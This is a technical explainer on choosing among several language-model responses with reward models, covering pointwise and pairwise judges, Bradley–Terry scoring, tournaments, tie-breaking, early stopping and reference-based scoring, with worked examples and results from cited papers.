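# Choosing the best of several language-model responses with a reward model: independent scoring, linear search, knockout tournaments and divide-and-conquer

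## What a reward model does when it must choose from a list

Best-of-n sampling gets better answers from a language model without retraining it. The language model writes n responses to the same prompt, a reward model judges them, and the system returns the one that comes out best. A reward model is any model trained or prompted to judge how good a response is. The method works because a language model picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a wrong answer on one attempt may get a right one on the next. Choosing among the responses is harder than writing more of them, and some ways of choosing need many more runs of the reward model than others.

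*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) works through a question from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament: in how many ways can the numbers 1 to 7 be arranged around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, if rotations and reflections count as different? The answer is 56. The 7 must stand between the 1 and the 2, which leaves eight arrangements for each of the seven places the 7 can take. One of the solutions shown in the paper stops at eight. Suppose a language model writes eight responses to this question, A to H. B, E and G give 56; A, C and F give 8; D and H give something else. The system must return one response without an answer key. A vote on the final answers ties between 56 and 8, and response A looks competent when read alone.

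In the simplest version of best-of-n, as *ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) defines it, the system samples n responses y to a prompt x and returns the y with the highest score r(x, y), where r is the reward model. This definition assumes that each response has its own score. Many current reward models don't score responses individually, which causes most of the complications of choosing from a list.

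Besides picking the best of eight answers to show a user, a reward model can help build training data and supply the rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model towards responses that earn a high reward. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) survey both uses in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), on a model for physical-world agents, gives an example of data building. The pipeline draws four reasoning traces for each question, and a language-model critic discards those that are incoherent, repetitive or poorly grounded in the image. In *Helios* (2025), on a language model for the energy sector, the reward model ranks the candidates and the top k are used for further fine-tuning.

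In reinforcement learning, every response needs a reward, not just the best one. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the reward model compares two responses at a time, so covering all pairs of the 16 responses to a prompt would take 120 comparisons. The developers instead arrange the responses in a circle and compare each with the next, which takes 16 comparisons.

### Discriminative and generative reward models

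A discriminative reward model turns a prompt and one response into one number. Developers usually build one by taking a language model and replacing the part that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs a score. They train it on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. These data are fairly cheap to collect because nobody has to rate how good either response is.

To get from pairs to scores, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If responses a and b have scores s_a and s_b, then

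P(a beats b) = σ(s_a − s_b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected) over the labelled pairs. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below.

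Liu and colleagues point out that the formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt would not change the loss, so a score of 3.1 means little without the score of another response to the same prompt. Training uses pairs of responses, but the trained model scores one response per call, so B's score is the same whether or not A is on the list.

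A generative reward model keeps the ability to write text and gives its verdict in words. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced scoring each response against a fixed reference response, describes a typical arrangement. The model receives the user's input, two responses, and an instruction to return "A" if the first response is better and "B" if the second is. The probability that the model assigns to "A" measures how strongly it favours the first response.

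The two kinds of reward model are mathematically similar. A language model computes a raw value, Z, for each word it might output next. When only the labels "A" and "B" are considered, the probability of "A" is σ(Z_A − Z_B), which is again the Bradley–Terry form. But both values of Z come from a text that contains both responses in a particular order. Both may change if response B is paired with a different opponent or the order is swapped, so B has no fixed score of its own.

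Wang and colleagues trained a generative and a discriminative reward model on the same preference data, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs from outside the training data, the generative model picked the better response 80.0% of the time and the discriminative model 74.1%. On test pairs from the same source as the training data, the discriminative model did better, at 69.3% against 66.8%. The generative model's advantage in this experiment was therefore on unfamiliar material, which is what most users will give a ready-made reward model.

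Generative models can also reason before they answer. In *GRAM-R2*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) train a model to write a rationale for its preference before giving the label. The model scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, a test of sensitivity to subtle errors and style, against 79.2% for a plain generative model and 76.0% for a discriminative one. It also had extra training on data without preference labels, so the gain can't be attributed to the written reasoning alone. Reasoning makes calls longer, and it may also make the model's scores less informative. *RRC* (2026) reports that generative models do much better than discriminative ones at ranking responses but bring only marginal gains as a source of scores for reinforcement learning. It attributes this to the label probabilities, which often collapse once the model has written its reasoning and no longer measure how much better one response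 is.

A generative reward model can score a response without comparing it to others. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains one that reads a single response, writes a critique and ends with a score. Because the model samples its critique, the score is partly random, and the same response might get a 7 on one call and an 8 on the next.

### What the model reads, what it outputs and what the user wants

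The terms pointwise, pairwise and listwise tend to conflate what a reward model reads with what it outputs. A pointwise scorer gives each response a single number, while a pairwise judge reads two responses and picks the better one. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) describes the general case, in which a model reads k responses and outputs k scores, where k can be one, two or more. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reads two responses, reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of each, and outputs a helpfulness score for each as well as a ranking. Someone who saw only the scores might take it for a pointwise scorer, but the model produces each score after reading both responses.

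Some models read many responses at once. In *GenSelect*, Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) give a reasoning model up to 16 solutions and ask for the index of the best.

| The model reads | It outputs | Finding the best of eight then takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| one response | a score | eight calls and a look at the highest score |
| two responses | a preference | several comparisons and a rule for combining them |
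| two responses | a score for each | the same, since the scores may depend on the opponent |
| many responses | the index of the best | one call, if all eight fit |
| many responses | a score for each, or an order | one call, if all eight fit |

The user may want either the best response or a full ranking. A full ranking takes more work because it also requires ordering responses that will never reach the user. If the reward model gives pointwise scores, sorting them produces the ranking. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) notes that pairwise preferences need a voting scheme or a tournament to turn them into an order.

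"Listwise" is the most confusing term. *EvoRS* (2026) uses it for a judge that compares a whole set of candidates at once, and treats picking a single winner as a special case. Song and colleagues use it in much the same way, and warn that such a judge's scores can shift when the set changes. But both *GRAM* papers have a section on "list-wise response ranking" in which the model never sees more than two responses at a time. As used here, "listwise" describes the task of picking the best member of a list or ordering the list, regardless of how much of it the model reads at a time.

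These distinctions determine whether the search procedure can affect the result. If each of the eight responses has one fixed score, the response with the highest score wins every comparison it enters. Every procedure that includes all eight responses therefore returns the same winner, unless there is a tie for the highest score.

If a pairwise judge prefers B to A, A to E, and E to B, the winner depends on the order of the comparisons. If the system compares A with B first and then brings in E, the winner is E, which has the right answer. If it compares B with E first and then brings in A, the winner is A, which has the wrong one. Such cycles are uncommon. Guan and Du found that their individual judges' preferences were free of cycles in 89 to 98% of the triples of candidate solutions they checked. Sampling a new score at each comparison has a similar effect, because a response can then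 lose by chance to one it would usually beat.

### Calls, rounds and selection accuracy

Scoring eight responses separately takes eight calls, or runs of the reward model. Comparing every pair takes 28 calls, or 56 if each pair is run in both orders. Running both orders is common practice because of position bias, a model's tendency to favour the response shown first, or the one shown second. Guan and Du use both orders for every comparison and choose at random when the two verdicts disagree.

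The number of calls determines the amount of computation, while the waiting time depends on the number of rounds. A round is a batch of calls that can run at the same time. Given enough hardware, eight separate scores need one round, but seven comparisons in a chain need seven, because each uses the winner of the one before. Toshniwal and colleagues work out an example with 64 candidates. A knockout of two-way comparisons takes 63 comparisons in six rounds, while a knockout in which the model reads 16 candidates at a time takes five comparisons in two rounds. Group size made almost no difference to how often they found a right answer, with a rate of 72.1% for both pairs and groups of 16.

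That trade is attractive, but four of the five calls are longer than ordinary ones because each has to hold 16 solutions. The model's context window, the amount of text it can take in, has room for about 41,000 tokens (word fragments), including its own reasoning. Longer lists therefore go through a knockout instead of a single call. The model also reads summaries of the solutions rather than the full reasoning, which brought no significant benefit in early trials. Pairwise calls are longer than pointwise ones too. Guan and Du estimate that their tournament reads up to about four times as much text as a method in which the same judges approve or reject each response alone. Counting calls is a fair way to compare schemes that use the same kind of call, but only a rough guide otherwise.

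Selection accuracy is how often the response finally chosen is correct or, where there is no right answer, the best available. It can be low even for a judge that does well on other measures. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a GPT-5 judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across the whole data set, but it picked the best of the four responses only 31.6% of the time. Choosing at random would do so 25% of the time. The judge was fairly good at telling which prompts had drawn good responses in general, which inflates the overall correlation but doesn't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27.

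Selection accuracy counts all wrong picks equally, even when some lose more quality than others. In one of Landesberg's examples, four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages 0.74, so a judge that always chose the second-best response would do worse, at 0.70. Landesberg therefore also reports recovery, the share of the possible gain over a random pick that the judge achieves. Recovery was 21.0% in the 5,000-prompt test.

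### The oracle

A selector can return a correct response only if the list contains one. The oracle is an ideal selector that always finds a correct response when there is one, so no real scheme can be more accurate. If each of the n responses on the list is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the oracle succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this formula under its usual name, Pass@k. If responses vary in quality instead of being simply right or wrong, the upper limit is the expected quality of the best response on the list. For a question that the language model gets right one time in five, the oracle's success rate is 20% with one response, 83% with eight and 97% with sixteen, so the second eight responses add much less than the first eight.

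Real selectors fall well short of an oracle that always picks a correct response when the list contains one. Toshniwal and colleagues tested 256 competition problems with 64 responses each, and the oracle reached 85.2% accuracy. Choosing the most common answer reached 68.4%, a discriminative reward model 66.8%, and their own method 72.1%, or 73.4% when they ran it eight times and took a vote. A longer list raises the oracle's accuracy but also gives the selector more wrong responses it could pick. With an imperfect reward model, a longer list can even lower the true quality of the chosen response, which researchers call over-optimisation.

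The oracle also makes it possible to tell a poor selector from a poor list. With 16 responses per problem from GPT-5.2 on the Harvard-MIT questions, Guan and Du's tournament answered only 41.9% correctly, but 57.0% of the problems had no correct response on the list. The tournament failed to choose an available correct response in only 1.1%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it answered 52.0% correctly and failed to choose an available correct response in 13.7%. When the list contained a correct response, the tournament therefore chose one about 97% of the time in the first case and 79% in the second. The second figure probably understates the tournament's ability a little, because some responses to a multiple-choice question will reach the right letter by luck. The oracle counts those as correct, although their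 reasoning gives a judge no good ground for choosing them.

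## Scoring every response once and taking the highest

A pointwise scorer scores the eight responses to the circle problem with eight calls in a single round, and the system returns the response with the highest score. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) bases its analysis on this arrangement because current software can sample and score responses in parallel.

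The scorer can be very small. *Language Ranker* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) trains one with fewer than half a million parameters, which reuses features that the language model already computed while writing each response. On competition mathematics problems with ten responses each, Llama 3.1 8B got 25.1% right with its first response, 45.8% with the response the small scorer rated highest, and 45.1% with the response rated highest by a reward model built from the full 8-billion-parameter model.

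Only the order of the scores affects the choice, so doubling every score, or applying any other strictly increasing function, leaves the same response on top. Calibration, which adjusts scores to fit a reference scale, can therefore make a judge look better without improving its choices. When Landesberg calibrated five judges with increasing functions, their overall correlation with the reference scores rose by about 23% on average, but recovery barely changed.

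### Why the search order cannot change the winner

If every response keeps one score throughout and a fixed rule settles ties, linear search, a knockout tournament and divide-and-conquer all return the same highest-scoring response. Linear search keeps a current best response and compares it with each of the others in turn. A knockout tournament pairs the responses, drops the losers and repeats until one response remains. Divide-and-conquer splits the list, finds the best of each part and compares the winners.

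To prove this, let T be the response with the highest score, with ties broken by the tie rule. Every other response has a lower score, or the same score and a later place under the rule, so T wins every comparison it enters. All three procedures drop a response only when it loses a comparison, so they never drop T. Each ends with a single response, which must be T.

The tie rule has to depend on the responses, not on the order in which the search compares them. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses a suitable rule, which picks whichever of the top-scoring responses was generated first. Keeping the current best in a tie is unsuitable because if B and G both score 8, linear search returns whichever it reaches first, and reversing the list changes the winner.

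The proof doesn't assume that the scores are right. If the reward model always gives A the highest score, every search will return A, however bad it is. The proof also doesn't cover second place. In a bracket of eight, the losing finalist can be anything from second to fifth best, because better responses may have been in T's half of the bracket.

A program built around matches can easily waste calls by scoring both responses at every match. Finding a winner takes n − 1 matches, so the program makes 2(n − 1) calls when n would be enough. That is 14 calls instead of 8 for eight responses, or 126 instead of 64 for 64 responses. With eight responses, it also takes three rounds in a knockout bracket and seven in a linear search. Storing each score after the first call avoids the repeated calls.

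If the scorer samples its score, the extra calls do further harm, because the best response is scored again in every match and could lose any of them. Suppose it outscores any given rival 90% of the time, independently at each match. In a bracket of eight, it has to win three matches, so it is chosen 73% of the time. In a linear search through the same eight, it is chosen 48% of the time if it comes first on the list and 90% if it comes last. If the program stores the scores, the proof applies again and the order no longer matters.

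### When a worse response gets the higher score

A score can be written as s = q + e, where q is the true quality of the response and e is the reward model's error. Assume that the errors are independent and follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If one response is better than another by d, the worse one gets the higher score whenever the difference between their errors exceeds d. That difference has a standard deviation of σ√2, so

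P(worse outscores better) = Φ(−d / (σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Say that B has a true quality of 8, A has 7, and σ is 1. A outscores B 24% of the time. This would fall to 8% if the gap were two points and rise to 36% if it were half a point. A mistake is more likely with a longer list. If B is one point better than each of seven equally good rivals, it outscores any given one of them 76% of the time but all seven only 39%.

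The winner's score also tends to be too high, because taking the maximum favours responses whose scores have positive errors. If all eight responses had a true quality of 7, the highest score would average 8.4. With 64 such responses it would average 9.3, although the response returned would be no better.

Landesberg gives a formula for the case where quality varies too. If quality and score are both normally distributed within a prompt, with correlation ρ, the expected quality of the chosen response, measured from the prompt's average, is ρ times that of the best response on the list. With four responses and the correlation of 0.27 found for the GPT-5 judge, the top score will on average be 1.03 standard deviations above the prompt's average, but the quality of that response will be only 0.28 above. The winner's score is therefore a poor guide to its quality and a poor basis for comparing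 answers to different prompts.

In this model, a longer list still helps on average if ρ is positive. Over-optimisation requires less regular errors, such as a few odd responses that the reward model greatly overrates and that turn up only when n is large. Sriraman and Block measure a reward model's error by how often it misorders two typical responses. They prove that if this error is small, best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the best possible win rate, where the win rate is how often the chosen response beats a fresh one from the same language model. Over-optimisation is still possible if n is too large.

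### Which errors averaging removes

Scoring each response several times and averaging helps only if the error changes between calls. Split the error into a part b, which is the same on every call, and a part e, which the reward model draws afresh. A model that overrates long responses will overrate a long response every time, so that error belongs to b. A generative scorer that happens to overlook a mistake in one critique and catch it in the next contributes to e. The average of k scores has an error variance of

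σ_b² + σ_e² / k.

More calls shrink only the second term. The table below gives the chance that A outscores B when B is one point better and a single score has a total error variance of 1.

| Scores averaged per response | All of the error repeats | 36% of the variance repeats | All of the error is redrawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 4 | 24% | 16% | 8% |
| 16 | 24% | 13% | 0.2% |

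A discriminative reward model belongs in the first column. It returns the same score on each call, so averaging repeated calls multiplies the computation without changing the result. A generative scorer usually belongs in the middle column. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) drew ten ratings for each response, with the judge's sampling set to moderate randomness. At least one rating in five differed from the response's most frequent rating. Turning the randomness off makes the scores almost repeatable, which is enough for the proof above, but they can still be just as wrong.

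Song and colleagues found that averaging several scores per response made their generative scorer more accurate. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks, which mostly test whether it scores the better of two responses higher, rose from 77.2% with one score per response to 79.6% with two and 81.4% with eight. The share of ties fell from 8.2% to 2.3% and then to 0.47%, which they name as a key reason for the gain. Fewer ties could explain most of it, because if the benchmarks count a tie as a mistake, settling the eliminated ties by coin toss would add nearly four points.

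Averaging can be limited to the top responses, since those far behind the leader rarely overtake it. In a trial on 500 prompts with four responses each, Landesberg raised the judge's accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4% by taking five scores per response, which required 20 calls per prompt instead of four. A version with fewer calls scores each response once and stops if the leader is ahead by at least ten points out of 100. Otherwise it rescores only the top two, up to three scores each. In a simulation on the same data, this reached 51.0% with 7.7 calls per prompt.

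### Tied scores

Generative scorers usually give whole numbers, on a scale such as 1 to 10, so they often tie. *IdeaReward* (2026) compared 21 pointwise scorers on research ideas. Language models restricted to whole-number ratings often gave equal scores in more than 40 to 60% of comparisons, while reward models with decimal scores tied far less. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found the same contrast on long texts. It counts a tie as a mistake, and its main results for generative models come from asking them to select a response instead of scoring each one.

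A finer scale doesn't necessarily help. The GPT-5 judge that Landesberg tested could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them. Two responses to the same prompt got the same score 67% of the time, and at least two responses tied for the top score on 99% of prompts. Taking the highest score therefore nearly always meant picking at random among the tied responses.

The small number of possible scores is probably not the main cause. In a simulation that held the judge's underlying noise constant, rounding the scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. Ten levels gave 51.1% and five gave 40.8%. Twenty levels would lower recovery only slightly if the judge spread the responses across them, but judges tend to bunch their ratings. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found that ratings were inflated and compressed near the top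 of the scale.

The cheapest remedy uses information that the judge has already computed. Before it outputs a score, a language model assigns a probability to each possible score. *TrustJudge* (2025) replaces the most likely score with the expected one:

expected score = Σ s · p(s).

Suppose the judge gives B a 60% chance of an 8, 30% of a 9 and 10% of a 7, and gives G a 60% chance of an 8, 10% of a 9 and 30% of a 7. Both would normally get an 8, but their expected scores are 8.2 and 7.8. Using expected scores takes no extra calls but requires access to the probabilities. It works less well when the judge writes a critique first, because the probabilities then describe only the scores that might follow that critique.

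Averaging scores from several calls also accounts for variation between critiques. In Landesberg's trial, scoring each response five times cut the share of prompts with a tied top score from 99% to 29%.

The system can also compare the tied responses directly. Landesberg collected 3,662 pairs in which the judge had scored both responses equally but the reference scores favoured one. When shown both responses together, the same judge preferred one in 97.9% of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Choosing among t tied responses takes t − 1 comparisons. The scores are no longer fixed at this stage, so with three or more tied responses the order of the comparisons can affect the winner.

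### Stopping at a good enough score

Even with fixed scores, a system that scores responses one at a time can save reward-model calls by stopping early. If the scale ends at 10 and ties go to the earliest response, the system can stop at the first 10 without changing the result, because no later response can displace it. If it stops before finding a 10, it may miss the highest-scoring response, and the order matters again because it returns the best response scored so far. If the language model generates each response only on request, stopping early also avoids generating the rest.

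The decision when to stop is a version of Pandora's box, a problem that the economist Martin Weitzman solved in the late 1970s. Each closed box holds a random reward and costs c to open, and the player may keep the best reward found. If the best so far is m, opening another box brings an expected gain of E[max(v − m, 0)], where v is the reward inside. This gain shrinks as m rises. The best policy is to stop once m reaches the threshold τ at which the gain equals the cost:

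E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c.

For example, if we replace each score with its percentile among all the responses the language model might write to the prompt, v is uniform between 0 and 1 and the expected gain is (1 − m)² / 2. If one more response is worth generating only when the expected gain exceeds half a percentile point, c is 0.005 and τ is 0.9. The system then stops at the first response in the top tenth. This takes ten responses on average, and the chosen response is at the 95th percentile on average. Best-of-n would need 19 responses to reach the same average percentile.

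In practice, the distribution of scores for a new prompt is unknown and has to be estimated as responses are generated. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) fit a curve to the upper half of the scores seen so far and use it to estimate the 99th percentile, κ. They then convert each score v into an "acceptance rate", which is 100% at or above κ and 2e^v / (e^v + e^κ) below it. A response one point short of κ gets 54%. This puts prompts with different score ranges on a common scale. The user can then set either a cost per response or a target acceptance rate.

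They tested the method on 200 prompts with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. For each combination they generated and scored 960 responses, then replayed them in 100 random orders. For target acceptance rates of 75% and above, the method needed 15 to 35% fewer responses than a fixed n that reached the same rate, with the largest savings at the highest targets. They measured success by the reward model's own scores, so the experiment doesn't show that users would find the answers equally good. Stopping at a threshold also favours responses that the reward model scored too high by mistake, much as taking the maximum does.

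The larger difficulty is waiting time. Ten responses written one after another take about ten times as long as ten written together. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) therefore allows only two batches. The system draws the second only if the expected gain justifies the extra responses and the extra wait. It predicts the wait from the time the first batch took. If the best response so far is at the 90th percentile, a second batch of eight would raise that by 3.2 points on average.

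The simulations cover 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt set. Deciding after each response whether to stop could save at most 48.75% of the responses while matching the average score percentile of best-of-40. The two-batch method saved 10.1%, or 25.0% when given each prompt's score distribution. These figures exclude waiting time. When each second of waiting counted as ten responses, the saving in responses and waiting combined was 14.0% if a batch's running time was proportional to its size, and 0.5% if running time didn't depend on size. Early stopping is therefore useful on a busy server where responses have to queue, but saves almost nothing where they can all run at once.

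A system with many prompts to answer can instead generate more responses for some prompts than for others. Raman and colleagues generate a small first batch for each prompt, estimate how much further responses would help, and divide the remaining budget accordingly. In their illustration, each response has a 95% chance of being correct for one prompt and a 5% chance for another. With 25 responses each, the expected number of prompts answered correctly is 1.72. Drawing ten responses for each and spending the other 30 on whichever prompt still lacks a correct one raises it to 1.87. On real prompts, their method was competitive with an even split of a budget 20% larger. It always uses the whole budget, so it doesn't reduce the number of responses when there is only one prompt.

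## Scoring each response against a reference response

A pairwise judge can give every response a score if all of them face the same opponent. The system picks one response from the list as the reference, has the judge compare each of the others with it, and uses the probability of beating the reference as the score. For their GRAM model, Wang and colleagues pick the reference at random and run each comparison in both orders to counter position bias. For a prompt x, a response y and a reference y_ref, the score is

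r(x, y) = [P("A" | x, y, y_ref) + P("B" | x, y_ref, y)] / 2.

"A" stands for the first response and "B" for the second, so both terms are probabilities that y wins. Suppose response D is the reference for the circle problem, and response B has an 85% chance of beating it when B comes first and 65% when B comes second. Response B then scores the average, 0.75. The reference itself gets 0.5 without a model call.

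The paper's text describes this score as a log-probability, but the formula averages ordinary probabilities and gives values from 0 to 1. Anyone implementing the method should follow the formula, because log-probabilities are never above zero and a reference with a score of 0.5 would always win against them.

The method takes n − 1 comparisons, or 2(n − 1) calls. For eight responses that is 14 calls, compared with eight shorter calls for a pointwise scorer and 56 calls for comparing all pairs in both orders. The comparisons are independent, so they can all run in one round. Once the system has stored the results, each response has a fixed score and every search order returns the same winner. The winner can still depend on which response served as the reference.

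### Why the reference should make no difference

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with score s_i beats the reference with probability σ(s_i − s_ref). This probability rises with s_i for any s_ref, so the responses rank in the same order whichever reference is used. The value of 0.5 for the reference is also correct, because σ(0) = 0.5. The table shows the results for three responses with Bradley–Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0.

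| Reference | B (s = 2) | A (s = 1) | D (s = 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| A | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| D | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

B comes first and D last in every row. Scores can be compared only within a row, because A's score ranges from 0.27 to 0.73 depending on which response it is compared against.

A constant position bias doesn't change this result. If a response leads the reference by d, and the judge adds b to the lead of whichever response comes first, the two probabilities are σ(d + b) and σ(d − b). Their average still rises with d and still equals 0.5 when d is zero. Using only one order would also rank the other responses correctly, but it would misplace the reference. With b = 1, a response half a point worse than the reference would score 0.62 when shown first and so rank above it. A system that takes its reference from outside the list could therefore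 use a single order and halve the number of calls, provided the bias is constant.

Wang and colleagues' accuracy figures on pairs of responses don't test how well a shared reference works. With only two responses, each serves as the other's reference, and the method amounts to an ordinary comparison in both orders. Their best-of-n experiment doesn't vary the reference either.

### Weak references and crowded scores

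Suppose two good responses are five and six points better than a very weak reference. Their scores are σ(5) = 0.9933 and σ(6) = 0.9975, only 0.004 apart. If the weaker of the two were the reference, the scores would be σ(0) = 0.5 and σ(1) = 0.731, which are 0.231 apart.

A small gap is enough if the judge's exact probabilities are available, but it is much less useful if the judge reports only which response won. In that case, both responses would beat the weak reference about 99% of the time, so they would nearly always tie. They would tie only half the time against a reference as good as the weaker response.

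Wang and colleagues train GRAM with label smoothing, which sets a target of 0.9 for the preferred label instead of 1. This keeps probabilities away from 0 and 1, but scores can still be very close together. A judge that fitted these targets perfectly would score the two responses 0.895 and 0.898.

Written reasoning can make scores crowd together even without a weak reference, because it often pushes label probabilities close to 0 or 1. *RRC* tested a generative model that reasons about a single response and then rates it, and 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

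Very strong references cause the same problem at the other end of the scale. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured the effect when ranking 22 language models on 750 prompts. They used each model in turn as the anchor, or reference, and compared the resulting ranking with one based on all pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rank correlation was 0.96 for a mid-ranking anchor, Gemma 3 27B, and 0.82 for the strongest model, o3. On about 500 of the prompts, o3 beat every other model, so these prompts revealed little about how the others compared. When two models faced o3 on the same prompt, the judge gave them different verdicts only 45% of the time, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, the best anchor on this measure.

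The choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge. Across five judges, the correlation with human rankings differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst anchors. When each judge compared all pairs, the correlation differed by 0.18 between the best and worst judges.

These results favour a mediocre reference for ranking a whole list, but a stronger reference can be better for picking the best response. Suppose one of eight responses is the reference, and a judge with consistent preferences records only whether each of the others wins or loses against it. If the reference is the fourth-best response, it separates 12 of the 21 pairs among the other seven, but the top three all beat it and tie. If it is the second-best, it separates only six pairs, but it identifies the best response, which is the only one that beats it. If the reference is itself the best, no other response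 beats it and its score of 0.5 is the highest.

Evidence from document search also supports using a strong reference when the top of the list matters most. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reference Documents for Zero-Shot Ranking via Large Language Models*, had a language model compare 100 search results with one reference document. A keyword search had already put the results in a rough order. References near the top of that order tended to produce better rankings on NDCG@10, a measure of the quality of the first ten results, and they recommend choosing one of the top two. A new list of responses has no such order, so a system would need another way to find a strong reference. It could first run a pointwise scorer that takes little compute, but this would add a round.

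### How the reference can decide the winner

The Bradley–Terry model rules out cyclic preferences, because they would require scores satisfying s_A > s_B > s_C > s_A. A real judge can still produce them, for example by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.7.

| Reference | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | C |
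| B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | A |
| C | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | B |

Each reference produces a different winner, the response that beats it. Only B has the right answer to the circle problem, so a random reference leads to the right answer one time in three, no better than picking a response at random. Repeating the comparisons with the same reference wouldn't help, because the probabilities themselves favour a different response for each reference.

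A reference can also mislead when the judge's preferences contain no cycle. Suppose the judge prefers B to A with probability 0.6, A to D with probability 0.9, and B to D with probability 0.8. A may do better than B against D because its confident style stands out more beside a poor response. The judge ranks B first, A second and D third, but if D is the reference, A gets the highest score. If A or B is the reference, B gets the highest score, because the judge then compares the two directly.

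### Averaging over several references

Using several references makes the result less dependent on any one of them. The system compares each response with k references from the list and averages its scores, counting 0.5 when a response is its own reference. For n responses, this takes k(n − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, since each pair of references needs only one. Eight responses need seven comparisons with one reference, 13 with two and 18 with three. Comparing each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls, but they still fit in one round. If every response is a reference, the method becomes a round-robin with 28 comparisons.

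In the example without a cycle, using all three responses as references gives B an average of 0.63, A 0.60 and D 0.27, so B wins. In the cyclic example, all three responses average 0.5. More references can't determine which is best, but the tie shows that the judge's scores favour none of them overall.

Li and colleagues found that five references usually worked better than one. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the average NDCG@10 on seven search collections was 0.426 for pointwise scoring, 0.496 with one reference, 0.515 with five, and 0.513 when comparing all pairs. But on another collection, an 11-billion-parameter judge did slightly worse with five references than with one. For 100 documents, using five references takes about 500 comparisons, while comparing all pairs takes 4,950.

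References can also come from outside the list. *RRC* does this to compute rewards for reinforcement learning. A fixed language model writes n anchors for each prompt, and the judge compares each of the m responses being scored with every anchor. The reward is proportional to the number of anchors that the response beats. The judge compares each pair once, in a random order, so the method takes mn calls.

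The paper's main experiments compare eight responses with eight anchors, which takes 64 comparisons, while comparing all pairs of responses would take 28, even though the paper presents anchors as the method that needs less computation. With m responses and n anchors, anchors take fewer comparisons only when n is below (m − 1)/2, which for eight responses means at most three anchors. The paper also wrongly gives the number of pairs, m(m − 1)/2, as O(m log m) instead of O(m²).

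The anchors produced better training results than a single reference. *RRC* tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a baseline model. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, the win rate was 35.8% when the reward was the probability of beating a single reference, 39.4% with eight anchors and 38.7% with all pairs.

Extra calls alone don't explain the gain. In a test with a smaller reward model and an equal number of calls, repeated comparisons with a single reference led to a win rate of 32.8%, compared with 35.8% for anchors. Repetition averages out the judge's random variation, and using different references also averages out the peculiarities of each one. The comparison is imperfect because the single reference came from the model in training and changed as that model improved, whereas the anchors stayed fixed.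 Adding anchors brought diminishing returns, and 256 anchors did slightly worse than smaller numbers.

*RankBuffer* (2026) later reported a much worse result with fixed anchors, using seven per prompt from Nectar, a public collection of ranked responses. The trained model averaged 51.6 on four chat and writing benchmarks, compared with 53.1 when trained with pointwise scores and 57.7 when trained with comparisons of all pairs. A likely cause is that as the model improves during training, more of its responses beat all seven anchors and receive the same top reward. The difference from *RRC*'s result suggests that the anchors' quality matters more than their number.

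### Placing responses among ordered anchors

*RankBuffer* proposes a way to use several anchors with fewer calls. The method keeps a list of anchors for each prompt, ordered from worst to best. Given the whole list and one new response, the judge places the response in the list. Four anchors create five possible positions, including below the worst and above the best. If two or more responses land in the same position, the judge ranks them together in a further call.

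Eight responses take eight calls in the first round and at most four in the second. If only the best response matters, the system can skip every position except the highest one that contains a response, which brings the total to eight or nine calls. First-round calls are longer than ordinary pairwise calls because each includes all the anchors.

In training, the method averaged 57.3 on the four benchmarks, against 57.7 for all pairs, and used about 37,000 calls instead of 104,000. Although its calls were longer, the judge processed less than half as much text. Removing the second round lowered the average to 54.3 and reduced the number of calls by only 16%. Giving the judge only the anchors' labels in order, without the anchors themselves, lowered the score on AlpacaEval 2 from 82.8 to 51.9.

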